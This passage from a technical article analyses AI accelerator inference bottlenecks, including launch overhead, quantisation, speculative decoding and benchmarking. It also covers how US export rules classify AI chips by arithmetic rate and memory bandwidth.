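|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Matrix units are busy, the chip is often at its power limit, and time grows with batch size | Higher clock, arithmetic in a smaller format |
| Memory bandwidth | Memory traffic is near its maximum, and a lower clock changes little | Fewer bytes per weight or cached value, more users per reading of the weights |
| Memory capacity | Requests queue, or the chip recomputes caches it had to discard | Smaller caches, more HBM, more chips |
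| Links | Chips wait for collectives, and adding chips helps little | Faster links for large messages, shorter delays for small ones |
| Software overhead | The GPU has idle gaps, and neither clock nor format matters much | Fewer and larger pieces of work, a faster host program |

A job can show several of these symptoms at once, because different steps can have different limits.

### One user on four GPUs

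In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) measured decode for a single user, as in a robot or an in-car assistant. Chen tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 16-bit weights on four Nvidia GPUs, at four context lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory on the smallest GPU, the L4, leaving 44. Each result is the median of 30 decode steps after five warm-up steps.

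At each step, Qwen reads 15.2 GB of weights and, with a 2,048-token context, 0.1 GB of cache. Dividing by each GPU's listed bandwidth gives the bound:

| GPU | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Bound (ms) | Measured (ms) | Bound ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 51.2 | 63.2 | 81% |
| L40S | 864 | 17.8 | 24.6 | 72% |
| A100 | 2,039 | 7.5 | 24.2 | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was only 3.7 times as fast. The A100 has 2.4 times the L40S's bandwidth but was only about 1% faster. Choosing between those two GPUs by bandwidth would have been the same kind of mistake as choosing by peak FLOPS. Across all settings, the median ratio was 26% on the H100, 28% on the A100, 52% on the L40S and 69% on the L4.

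Chen suspected that the host computer was limiting speed. A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, and the host's processor normally launches each one separately. Qwen needs roughly 280 launches per token. A fast GPU can run out of work while it waits for the next launch, whereas on a slow GPU the launches finish while the memory is still busy. Nvidia's CUDA Graphs records the whole series once and replays it with a single command, without changing the kernels. Chen decided in advance that a speedup from CUDA Graphs of less than about 1.15 on the H100, or more than that on the L4, would refute the explanation.

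Across ten sessions on the H100, the graph cut the average step from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.259×. On the L4, the speedup was 1.028×. Repeating the test mattered because an early draft reported 1.72× for the H100 from a single session with an unusually slow baseline.

Launch overhead therefore explains part of the gap, but not most of it. The graph removed 3.05 of the 10.25 milliseconds above the bound, and the H100 still took 2.6 times as long as the bound. Chen's conclusion that launch overhead is "the binding constraint" goes further than the experiment supports. Each kernel reads only about 54 MB on average, which would take 16 microseconds at full bandwidth, so some of the remaining time probably goes to starting and finishing the kernels on the GPU.

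SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* supports this reading, describing delays that persist even with CUDA Graphs and dominate when a token takes less than about a millisecond. Memory latency has not improved from one GPU generation to the next, although bandwidth has. The program TileRT combines the whole decode step into a single kernel that keeps running. On one B200 server running GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, it generated up to 500 tokens per second for each user, roughly a threefold gain.

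When Mistral's context grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens on the L4, the bound rose by 6 milliseconds but the measured step time rose by 90. Chen attributes the difference to attention arithmetic that the bound leaves out. Extra copies of the cache could also have contributed, by making the program move more bytes than the model needs. In a test with four users on the H100, the caches should have grown by 3.3 GB over the same range of contexts, but peak memory use grew by 56 GB.

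Profiling can also distort the measurement. Chen's profiler, which records kernels as they run, made an H100 step 3.2 times as long but an L4 step only 1% longer. Profilers are useful for finding where the time goes, but the total time should come from a run without one.

The study covers small models on rented Nvidia GPUs, mostly with one user, so its percentages do not apply to a busy service. With CUDA Graphs on, going from one user to four raised the H100's output 3.2 times, a far larger gain than CUDA Graphs had given a single user. With four users, the speedup from CUDA Graphs fell to 1.11 times at the shortest context and 1.04 times at the longest.

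### A roofline with launch overhead

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Time-Based Roofline for Deep Learning Performance Analysis*, had already added launches to the roofline. They compare times instead of rates:

time ≥ max(FLOPs ÷ peak, bytes ÷ bandwidth, launches × time per launch)

Launches on Nvidia's V100 took a measured average of 4.2 microseconds each. If the arithmetic time and the memory time are both shorter than the total launch time, the job is overhead-bound. Using times also avoids a common misreading of the ordinary roofline, which is to assume that a program with higher FLOPS finishes sooner. It can finish later if it does more arithmetic.

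Wang and colleagues tested the model on an LSTM, which processes a sequence one step at a time. The number of kernel launches limited its speed, so the running time stayed the same as the batch grew from 16 to 128. That flat running time could be mistaken for a sign that the chip was waiting for weights. For the same forward pass, PyTorch launched 36 kernels and two versions of TensorFlow launched 277 and 243. At 4.2 microseconds each, the launches took at least 0.15 milliseconds in PyTorch and more than a millisecond in TensorFlow. Wang and colleagues calculated that the batch would have to reach about 3,000 before launches stopped being the limit.

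A faster chip is more likely to be overhead-bound. A V100 can read 3.5 MB from memory in 4.2 microseconds, while an H100 can read 14 MB, so a kernel large enough to hide its launch time on the V100 may not be large enough to do so on the H100.

The formula still gives only a lower bound. For Chen's H100 test, 280 launches at 4.2 microseconds each take 1.2 milliseconds, well below the 4.6 milliseconds of memory time, so the job would be memory-bound according to the formula. The real host program took longer than 1.2 milliseconds because each launch also passed through layers of Python and PyTorch code.

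### Large batches that look compute-bound

Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, used hardware counters to test whether a job has become compute-bound when its output stops rising with batch size. They ran four models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights, small enough to leave room for large batches on an H100 with 64 GB of memory.

One of them, OPT-2.7B, produced 225 tokens per second with one user and 7,607 with 256 users, so throughput rose only 34 times. The arithmetic units were still mostly idle. Batching raised the arithmetic intensity of the weight multiplications, but attention stayed between 0.5 and 1 FLOP per byte at every batch size. The attention formula gives at most 1 for these models, because they store 16-bit caches and every head has its own keys and values. At the largest batches, attention read memory at 93 to 96% of the maximum rate in the researchers'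 roofline.

But bandwidth was the limit only during attention. Over whole decode steps, OPT-1.3B used less than half of the available bandwidth on average, and for much of the time no kernel was running because the host was preparing the next step. Recasens and colleagues filled those gaps by running a second copy of the model on the same GPU:

| OPT-1.3B | Tokens per second | Time between tokens (ms) | Average memory reads, share of maximum | Time with no kernel running |
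|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, largest batch | 10,970 | 74 | 47% | 37% |
| One copy, batch of 96 | 9,120 | 14 | 47% | 23% |
| Two copies, batch of 96 | 12,310 | 19 | 67% | 6% |
| Two copies, batch of 256 | 14,670 | 37 | 68% | 8% |

A second copy raised output by up to 34% over the largest single batch, with no change to the chip. The table also shows that the largest batch gained little over a batch of 96, which produced 83% as much output and delivered tokens to each user five times as fast.

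The technique needs spare memory for a second set of weights. It did not work for the study's 7- and 13-billion-weight models because their best batch sizes left too little memory. Models with grouped-query or latent attention read less cache per token, so attention's share of their running time should grow more slowly with batch size.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits, so going from 16 bits to 4 should make memory-bound decode for a single user almost four times as fast. Chen tried three ways of doing this on the L4, where the 16-bit model already ran close to the bandwidth bound:

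| Qwen-2.5-7B on the L4 | Step (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 62.3 | – |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 59.4 | 1.05× |
| AutoAWQ with Marlin kernels, 4-bit | 45.2 | 1.38× |
| ExLlamaV2, about 4-bit | 17.4 | 3.59× |

The weights shrank by about the same factor each time, and the difference in speed came from the software. To run faster, the program has to read the packed 4-bit values and expand them on the chip, just before the multiplication. Bitsandbytes instead expands them to 16 bits in a separate step, which brings back much of the memory traffic. The Marlin kernels originally targeted Nvidia's A100 generation, while ExLlamaV2 has kernels tuned for the L4's generation. An operator should therefore time a quantised model before assuming that its smaller file makes it faster.

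With ExLlamaV2, the L4 took 17.4 milliseconds per token and cost $0.30 an hour to rent. The H100 took 11.8 milliseconds with CUDA Graphs and cost $3.50 an hour. Chen puts the L4's cost per token at about a sixth of the H100's, though these figures give closer to an eighth. Either way, the comparison is biased towards the L4, because the H100 was running the 16-bit model and serving only one user.

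Shrinking the weights helps less when they are a smaller part of the work. On the H100, 4-bit weights would save at most 3.4 milliseconds of reading, so if nothing else changed, the 11.8-millisecond step would become 1.4 times as fast rather than four times. Users' caches also reduce the gain. When two H100s serve Llama 3 70B, cutting its weights from 8 bits to 4 roughly doubles the speed limit for one user but raises it by only 28% for 350 short requests. The smaller weights would also free 35 GB for more users' caches, which may be worth more than the speed.

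Once a job is compute-bound, smaller weights help only if the arithmetic also runs in the smaller format. In SemiAnalysis's measurements of Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 on the B200, tokens cost 2.5 to 2.7 times as much with 4-bit integer weights as with Nvidia's NVFP4 format. Both versions store weights in about 4 bits, so most of NVFP4's saving must come from faster arithmetic and better kernels rather than smaller weights.

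### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses idle arithmetic units to get several tokens from one reading of the weights. *A3C3* (Yildirim, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes the usual form, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens one after another, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass, as it would process a short prompt.

If the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the software accepts the token with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement token from an adjusted distribution. The output has exactly the same probabilities as in ordinary decoding. Another method, Medusa, adds extra prediction heads to the large model, so it needs no separate draft model.

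Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, independently of the others, and the draft has k tokens. The second token counts only if the first two both pass, which has probability a², and the third only with probability a³. Every pass also produces one token from the large model itself, either the replacement for a rejected token or an extra one after a fully accepted draft. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

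1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

| Acceptance rate | 1 drafted token | 4 drafted tokens | 8 drafted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

DeepSeek's results fit the formula. In its paper on the hardware behind DeepSeek-V3, the company reported that the model accepted one extra predicted token 80 to 90% of the time, which made generation 1.8 times as fast.

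Drafting also takes time. If one pass of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, the speedup from drafting k tokens is the expected number of tokens divided by 1 + kc. With c at 5% and an acceptance rate of 80%, four drafted tokens give a speedup of 2.8. At an acceptance rate of 50%, four drafted tokens give 1.6 and eight give only 1.4, because the large model rejects most of the longer draft.

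Speculative decoding also helps with long contexts, where batching cannot. All the drafted tokens belong to one user, so a single read of that user's cache serves all of them.

Large batches can remove the benefit of speculative decoding, because checking drafts takes extra time once the arithmetic units are fully busy. With four drafted tokens, each user adds five tokens to a pass, so an H100 reaches its threshold of 295 tokens at 59 users. For the full batch of 350 users on two H100s, checking the drafts would take about 63 milliseconds at peak speed, compared with 23.5 for an ordinary memory-bound step. At an 80% acceptance rate, speculative decoding would still be about a quarter faster than ordinary decoding. But at 65% of peak, the speed the H100 reached in large 8-bit multiplications, it would be slower.

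A mixture-of-experts model reads more weights to check drafted tokens, even for one user, because the tokens may need different experts. If Kimi K3 picked experts at random, five tokens would use about 77 experts per layer, compared with 16 for one token. The chips would read 1.7 times as many bytes, which would cut a 3.4-fold gain to about twofold.

Software support can also decide the result. When SemiAnalysis tested Kimi K3 in 2026, the model was too big for one B200 server, so the serving program vLLM had to place different layers on different servers. Speculative decoding did not work with that arrangement at first. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that AMD's MI355X was well ahead of the B200 as a result.

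### Separate servers for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode compete when they share a chip. On two H100s, prefill for an 8,192-token prompt to Llama 3 70B takes at least 0.3 seconds. If the software runs it in one pass, 64 other users who normally receive a token every 13 milliseconds receive no tokens during that time. The software can instead split the prompt across about 36 decode steps, using the arithmetic capacity those steps leave idle, but the new user then waits almost half a second for a first token.

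Disaggregated serving puts the two phases on different groups of chips. One group processes prompts and sends the finished KV caches to the other, which only decodes. Each group can then use the batch size and the split of the model across chips that suit its own limit. Moving the cache usually adds little delay. An 8,192-token cache for this model occupies 1.3 GB at 8 bits and crosses a 50 GB/s network link in 27 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the prefill time.

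Results from using separate groups of GPUs for each phase vary widely. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues found that the most competitive Nvidia systems, racks of GB200 and GB300 GPUs, relied on this split to combine high output with reasonable speed for each user. On AMD's MI355X, using one group of eight GPUs for each phase gave only a slight gain at high throughput and was slower than a shared setup when users needed fast answers. At medium and high speeds per user, users also waited much longer for the first token.

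Separating prefill from decode helps less when prompts are short, when traffic is light, or when the mix of prompts and answers keeps changing, because one group of accelerators sits idle while the other has a queue. Reused context also reduces the benefit. In a long coding session, most of each prompt repeats earlier text that the system may already have cached, so there is much less prefill to move.

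### What a benchmark has to publish

These remedies can change a chip's speed by more than a new hardware generation does, so a tokens-per-second figure means little without its test conditions. Software alone can nearly double the figure. SemiAnalysis reports that an update to the serving program SGLang, together with related changes, raised DeepSeek R1 output on the same B200s from 508 to 907 tokens per second per GPU.

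Software can also reverse the ranking of two accelerators. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that AMD's MI325X beat Nvidia's H200 on Llama 3 405B when both used vLLM. When the H200 used Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM instead, its throughput was up to 1.5 times the MI325X's at similar response times.

The size of the model also matters. SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100* lists the MI300X with 1.32 times the H100's dense 8-bit FLOPS and 1.58 times its memory bandwidth. In the 2025 tests, the MI300X beat the H100 on the 405-billion-weight Llama but lost on the 70-billion-weight one when users needed fast replies, so no single ratio could have predicted both results.

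In *InferenceMAX™*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) introduced a public benchmark that reruns its tests every night, because results go out of date within weeks. They list the model, number format, GPU, serving software, number of chips, prompt and answer lengths, and number of simultaneous requests. They also plot total output against the speed each user receives. They did not at first state whether programs could warm up before the timer started. Nvidia's submission did and AMD's did not, so SemiAnalysis banned warm-up and made the test longer.

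By February 2026 the benchmark was called InferenceX (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026, *InferenceX v2*). In August SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays the timing and structure of real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The recordings leave out the users' text and code but keep the request lengths, pauses and repeated context (SemiAnalysis, *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*). In the DeepSeek V4 Pro tests, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, while the longest prompts in the original benchmark had 8,192 tokens.

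Such long contexts make memory capacity more important. The B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200, but about twice as much room for caches, because the weights take up the same space on both. With 384 sessions running at once, a B300 server already had 91% of the required context in HBM. A B200 server had 73% with only 196 sessions, and fetched nearly 20% from slower host memory.

A benchmark that reports response speed should include the wait for the first token. If a system takes 10 seconds to start and then generates 413 tokens at 100 per second, the user receives about 29 tokens per second over the whole request. The benchmark should also measure output quality, because a smaller number format can speed up answers while making them worse. InferenceX checks accuracy at every point it publishes.

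Some rankings from 2026 apply only to the software and arithmetic precision tested. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X with some software roughly matched the performance per dollar of Nvidia's B200 until 21 August, when improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 on Qwen 3.5 397B. That comparison used 8-bit arithmetic on every chip, so it excluded the Nvidia chips' faster 4-bit mode.

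MLPerf publishes results in rounds instead of nightly. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to reach a set accuracy, so a company can't gain speed by making the model less accurate. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that Nvidia led every training test in November. It was the only company with results in all of them, so it may have had little competition in some. In MLPerf Endpoints, a new set of tests, Rubin delivered more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt on agent workloads.

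For buyers who want one number per chip, Epoch AI has proposed an inference index that combines FLOPS with memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It should be better than peak FLOPS for shortlisting chips, but it cannot replace testing the buyer's own model at the required response speed.

### Nvidia's thirtyfold claim

*More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, reports that throughput per dollar on AgentX rose by up to 30 times from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, while HBM capacity per GPU rose by only about 3%. Capacity changed less than the other specifications, so this comparison is weak evidence that better design made up for scarce memory. Memory bandwidth rose 2.4 times, from 8 to 19.2 TB/s, dense 4-bit arithmetic rose 2.3 times, from 15 to 35 PFLOPS, and NVLink bandwidth rose 1.7 times.

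With the same software and batch size, those increases would make a Rubin GPU at most about 2.4 times as fast. The rest of the gain has to come from different software or batch sizes, or from the test conditions. An earlier Nvidia post gives the conditions for a thirtyfold gain per megawatt. The model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, each user received 160 tokens per second, and the baseline was a rack of 72 GB300s, which are Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Nvidia made the measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them.

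The response speed could account for much of the gain. At 160 tokens per second, a system without speculative decoding has 6.25 milliseconds for each step. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the older system needs 6 milliseconds per step for weights and fixed delays, which leaves 0.25 for users' caches. A system that is 2.4 times as fast at everything needs 2.5 milliseconds for the fixed part, which leaves 3.75, and it also handles each cache 2.4 times as fast. It can serve

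(3.75 × 2.4) ÷ 0.25 = 36

times as many users. At 80 tokens per second, the same two systems would differ by a factor of only 3.7. A large ratio can therefore mean that the older system was close to the fastest speed it could offer.

Software probably contributed as well. Elmeleegy credits 4-bit weights and caches, spreading the model over 72 GPUs, and moving inactive caches to cheaper memory. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* adds separating prefill from decode and using kernels that combine arithmetic with communication. However, GB300 racks also have 72 linked GPUs and 4-bit arithmetic, so these techniques can explain the difference only if Rubin used them more effectively. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* puts the saving in cost per token at up to 35 times, while Elmeleegy's later post puts it at 30.

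Similar caution applies to Nvidia's claim that the GB300 has about 80 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on Kimi K3. Quilici and colleagues note that developers had not focused on optimising Kimi K3 for the H200's generation, so part of that ratio is due to less optimised software on the H200.

Other measurements of Rubin are lower. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) tested engineering samples on DeepSeek R1 in July and found 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200 and 5 times the performance per dollar. The cloud company CoreWeave measured 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as on Blackwell. These tests differ in model, baseline and age of software, so they do not refute the figure of 30. An operator whose users need about 160 tokens per second from a very large model might see a gain that large, but one whose users accept slower answers should plan for much less.

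## Export rules written in FLOPS

An operator can test a chip before buying it, but an export rule has to classify even chips that nobody has designed yet. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of AI chips to China, classifying them mainly by peak arithmetic rate.

### Total processing performance

The main limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October 2023. They use two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

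TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

TPP uses the dense rate and counts a multiply-add as two operations. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both 16-bit (989 teraflops × 16) and 8-bit (1,979 teraflops × 8) formats. TPP therefore avoids two of the distortions in advertised figures, since neither sparsity nor a switch from 16 to 8 bits raises the H100's score.

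The second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, this number is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

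Taken together, the thresholds that Export Compliance Daily lists cover a data-centre chip if it meets any of these conditions:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and performance density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 3.2

The 2022 rules also limited the speed of links between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic rate but reduced NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on this chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that BIS dropped the link-speed limit in 2023, which left arithmetic and die area as the only numerical tests.

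### The H20

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, and its performance density is below 3.2 if its die is the same size as the H100's. Because the 2023 limits did not cover memory, Nvidia could give the H20 more memory than the H100.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit dense TFLOPS | 989 | 148 | 0.15 |
| 8-bit dense TFLOPS | 1,979 | 296 | 0.15 |
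| TPP | 15,800 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Performance density | 19 | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| HBM (GB) | 80 | 96 | 1.20 |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 1.00 |

The H20's ridge point is 37 FLOPs per byte at 16 bits and 74 at 8 bits, an eighth of the H100's. Training and long prefills do far more FLOPs per byte than either chip's ridge point, so they should take up to 6.7 times as long on the H20. Processing a 1,024-token prompt with Llama 3 70B takes at least 245 milliseconds on two H20s and 37 on two H100s.

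Decode speed depends on the batch size. The next table lists upper limits in tokens per second, using the same 8-bit model and average context of 1,536 tokens as the earlier Llama calculation.

| Batch size | Two H100s: each user | Two H100s: total | Two H20s: each user | Two H20s: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 | 115 | 115 |
| 32 | 87 | 2,800 | 103 | 3,300 |
| 64 | 78 | 5,000 | 65 | 4,150 |
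| 350 | 43 | 14,900 | 12 | 4,150 |

The H20s generate tokens about a fifth faster than the H100s until their arithmetic units are fully busy, at around 41 users. Adding more users doesn't increase their total throughput, and the H100s overtake them at about 51 users. The H20s are faster again with long contexts. At 131,072 tokens per request, two H20s can hold five requests and generate about 225 tokens per second, while two H100s can hold four and generate about 170.

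Measurements support the prediction for prefill and show that the advantage in decode is narrow. In 2025 LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, published results for DeepSeek's models on both chips. A server of eight H100s processed about 52,000 prompt tokens per second or generated about 22,000. A server of eight H20s processed about 16,500 or generated about 5,700. The H100s were about 3.2 times as fast at prefill and 3.9 times as fast at decode, but these ratios are approximate because the prompts in the H20 test were about twice as long.

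The prefill gap is smaller than 6.7 because the H20s came closer to their peak. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, which takes 74 billion FLOPs, so the H20s ran at about half their 8-bit peak and the H100s at about a quarter. The H20s decoded more slowly than expected from their higher memory bandwidth, partly because the tests used large batches. DeepSeek's latent attention also does up to 512 FLOPs per byte of cache, well above the H20's ridge point, so attention itself is compute-bound there.

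For a single user, software overhead can hide most of the H20's bandwidth advantage over the H100. An H100 took 11.8 milliseconds per token in Chen's test, and the H20's extra bandwidth would cut that by less than a millisecond, or about 6%.

### How memory entered the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted memory itself in December 2024. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers HBM stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. All HBM then in production exceeded this limit. An HBM4 stack measuring 12.8 by 11 mm and supplying 2,048 GB/s has about 14.5 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS limited bandwidth density because chip designers could get around a limit on total bandwidth by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

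The agency's reasoning resembles the roofline. It argued that when logic gets faster, memory capacity and bandwidth must also grow for the processor to use its full capabilities. The agency was targeting China's own accelerators, which depended on imported HBM. Exporters can still send stacks below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre to packaging plants under certain conditions. For example, if a foreign plant returns finished chips, the exporter must count the stacks inside and resolve any discrepancy above 1%.

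The HBM rule does not apply to memory packaged with a processor. BIS judges such a chip by its TPP and performance density, so the H20 could still be exported to China with 96 GB of HBM, although the same stacks would have needed a licence if shipped separately.

The US government closed that gap in April 2025 with a letter to Nvidia instead of a published rule. Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. By August the government had begun to grant licences for the H20.

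A bandwidth limit for complete chips entered the published rules on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

| | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
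| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 19,200 | No |
| AMD MI455X | 161,000 | 23,300 | No |

Both limits lead to the same result for these five chips, so the bandwidth limit has no effect on them. It would matter for a chip with moderate arithmetic performance and very fast memory, but it applies only to chips that BIS already controls. A chip with a TPP of 2,300, a performance density below 3.2 and 8 TB/s of bandwidth would fall outside the published limits, and only a letter like the one Nvidia received would cover it.

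The rule also had an uneven effect on the chips China could buy. Compared with the H20, the H200 has 6.7 times the arithmetic rate but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth and about 1.5 times the memory. Access to the H200 would therefore help Chinese companies much more with training and prefill than with generating text for a few users at a time.

Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips to confirm that TPP, DRAM bandwidth, link bandwidth and HBM capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. The applicant also has to state the chip's power consumption at its maximum TPP. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half of its American sales, measured in TPP.

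### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones.

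BIS wants to prevent both training and running advanced models, but the threshold counts only arithmetic. The table shows the maximum number of each chip that the threshold allows.

| | H100 | H200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 757 | 757 | 85 |
| 16-bit dense PFLOPS | 749 | 749 | 340 |
| 8-bit dense PFLOPS | 1,498 | 1,498 | 1,488 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2,540 | 3,630 | 1,630 |
| HBM (TB) | 61 | 107 | 24 |

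A customer within the limit gets more than twice the memory bandwidth and over four times the memory with H200s as with Rubins. Under this rule, H200s are the better choice for memory-bound decode, although they need far more electricity. H20s do not count toward the limit because the rule covers only chips that meet the 2023 thresholds.

Congress is considering limits that include bandwidth. Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a version of the AI Overwatch Act in June. It would require a licence, with at least 30 days' notice to Congress, for any data-centre chip that meets one of the 2023 thresholds or one of these:

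- DRAM bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s
- Link bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s
- A total of at least 1,700 GB/s for the two together

The H20 exceeds the first and third. The combined limit would keep a designer from staying just under each of the other two.

BIS would have to deny every licence for a stricter category of chips, defined by arithmetic performance alone. It covers chips with a TPP of at least 21,000, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is at least 21. Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 would only have to meet the 2023 thresholds to be covered. The H200 would avoid the ban, while a new version of the H20 with much faster memory would need a licence but would not be automatically denied one.

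Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. None of the three bills is law yet. Faisal also reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200s it had licences for.

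### What each kind of limit lets through

A limit on peak arithmetic is easy to apply because an official needs only a specification sheet and the size of the die. Software updates do not change peak arithmetic, but they can nearly double measured tokens per second, so a limit on that figure would need constant revision. Peak arithmetic is also the right measure for large-scale training, which is mostly compute-bound.

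However, a per-chip limit does not restrict how many chips a buyer can use. Seven H20s have slightly more peak arithmetic than one H100 and over eight times its memory bandwidth. H20s are also easier to keep busy in a large group, because each needs only about 660 FLOPs per byte sent over NVLink to reach its 8-bit peak, while an H100 needs about 4,400. The seven H20s, at 400 watts each, are rated at four times the H100's power. The 2023 limits therefore make training more expensive without preventing it, and they restrict text generation much less.

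The case for adding bandwidth to the rules has grown stronger as companies use more computing power to run models. Reinforcement learning also makes text generation part of training. The model generates many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. A chip that is slow at training but fast at decode can generate the attempts while other chips update the weights.

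Memory capacity probably contributed more than bandwidth to the H200's gain over the H100. BIS has laboratories check HBM capacity but sets no limit on it.

Bandwidth is about as easy to check as arithmetic speed, since specification sheets list both. But a low bandwidth limit also covers products that few people would consider a threat. Eleven GDDR7 graphics memory chips at 128 GB/s each exceed 1,400 GB/s in total. This may be why Mast's amendment exempts products that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

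A limit on bandwidth alone would fail in the opposite way. An accelerator with the H100's arithmetic throughput and ten GDDR7 memory chips would have 1,280 GB/s of bandwidth and a 16-bit ridge point of about 770 FLOPs per byte. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices would still be compute-bound. The accelerator could therefore do much of the work of training, although the buyer would have to split a model across more accelerators because each has little memory.

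Combining the limits covers both cases but does not cover memory other than DRAM. Groq's chip has a TPP of about 6,000 and reads its SRAM at 80 TB/s, more than twelve times the January limit, but has no DRAM bandwidth. It would qualify for case-by-case review if it met the other conditions. High-bandwidth flash, once it ships, would not count as DRAM either. BIS could not just add SRAM to the existing total, because the H100's shared memory alone supplies 31 TB/s, already above the limit. BIS would need a separate limit, probably on SRAM capacity, since a chip can use SRAM bandwidth for decode only if the model fits in SRAM.
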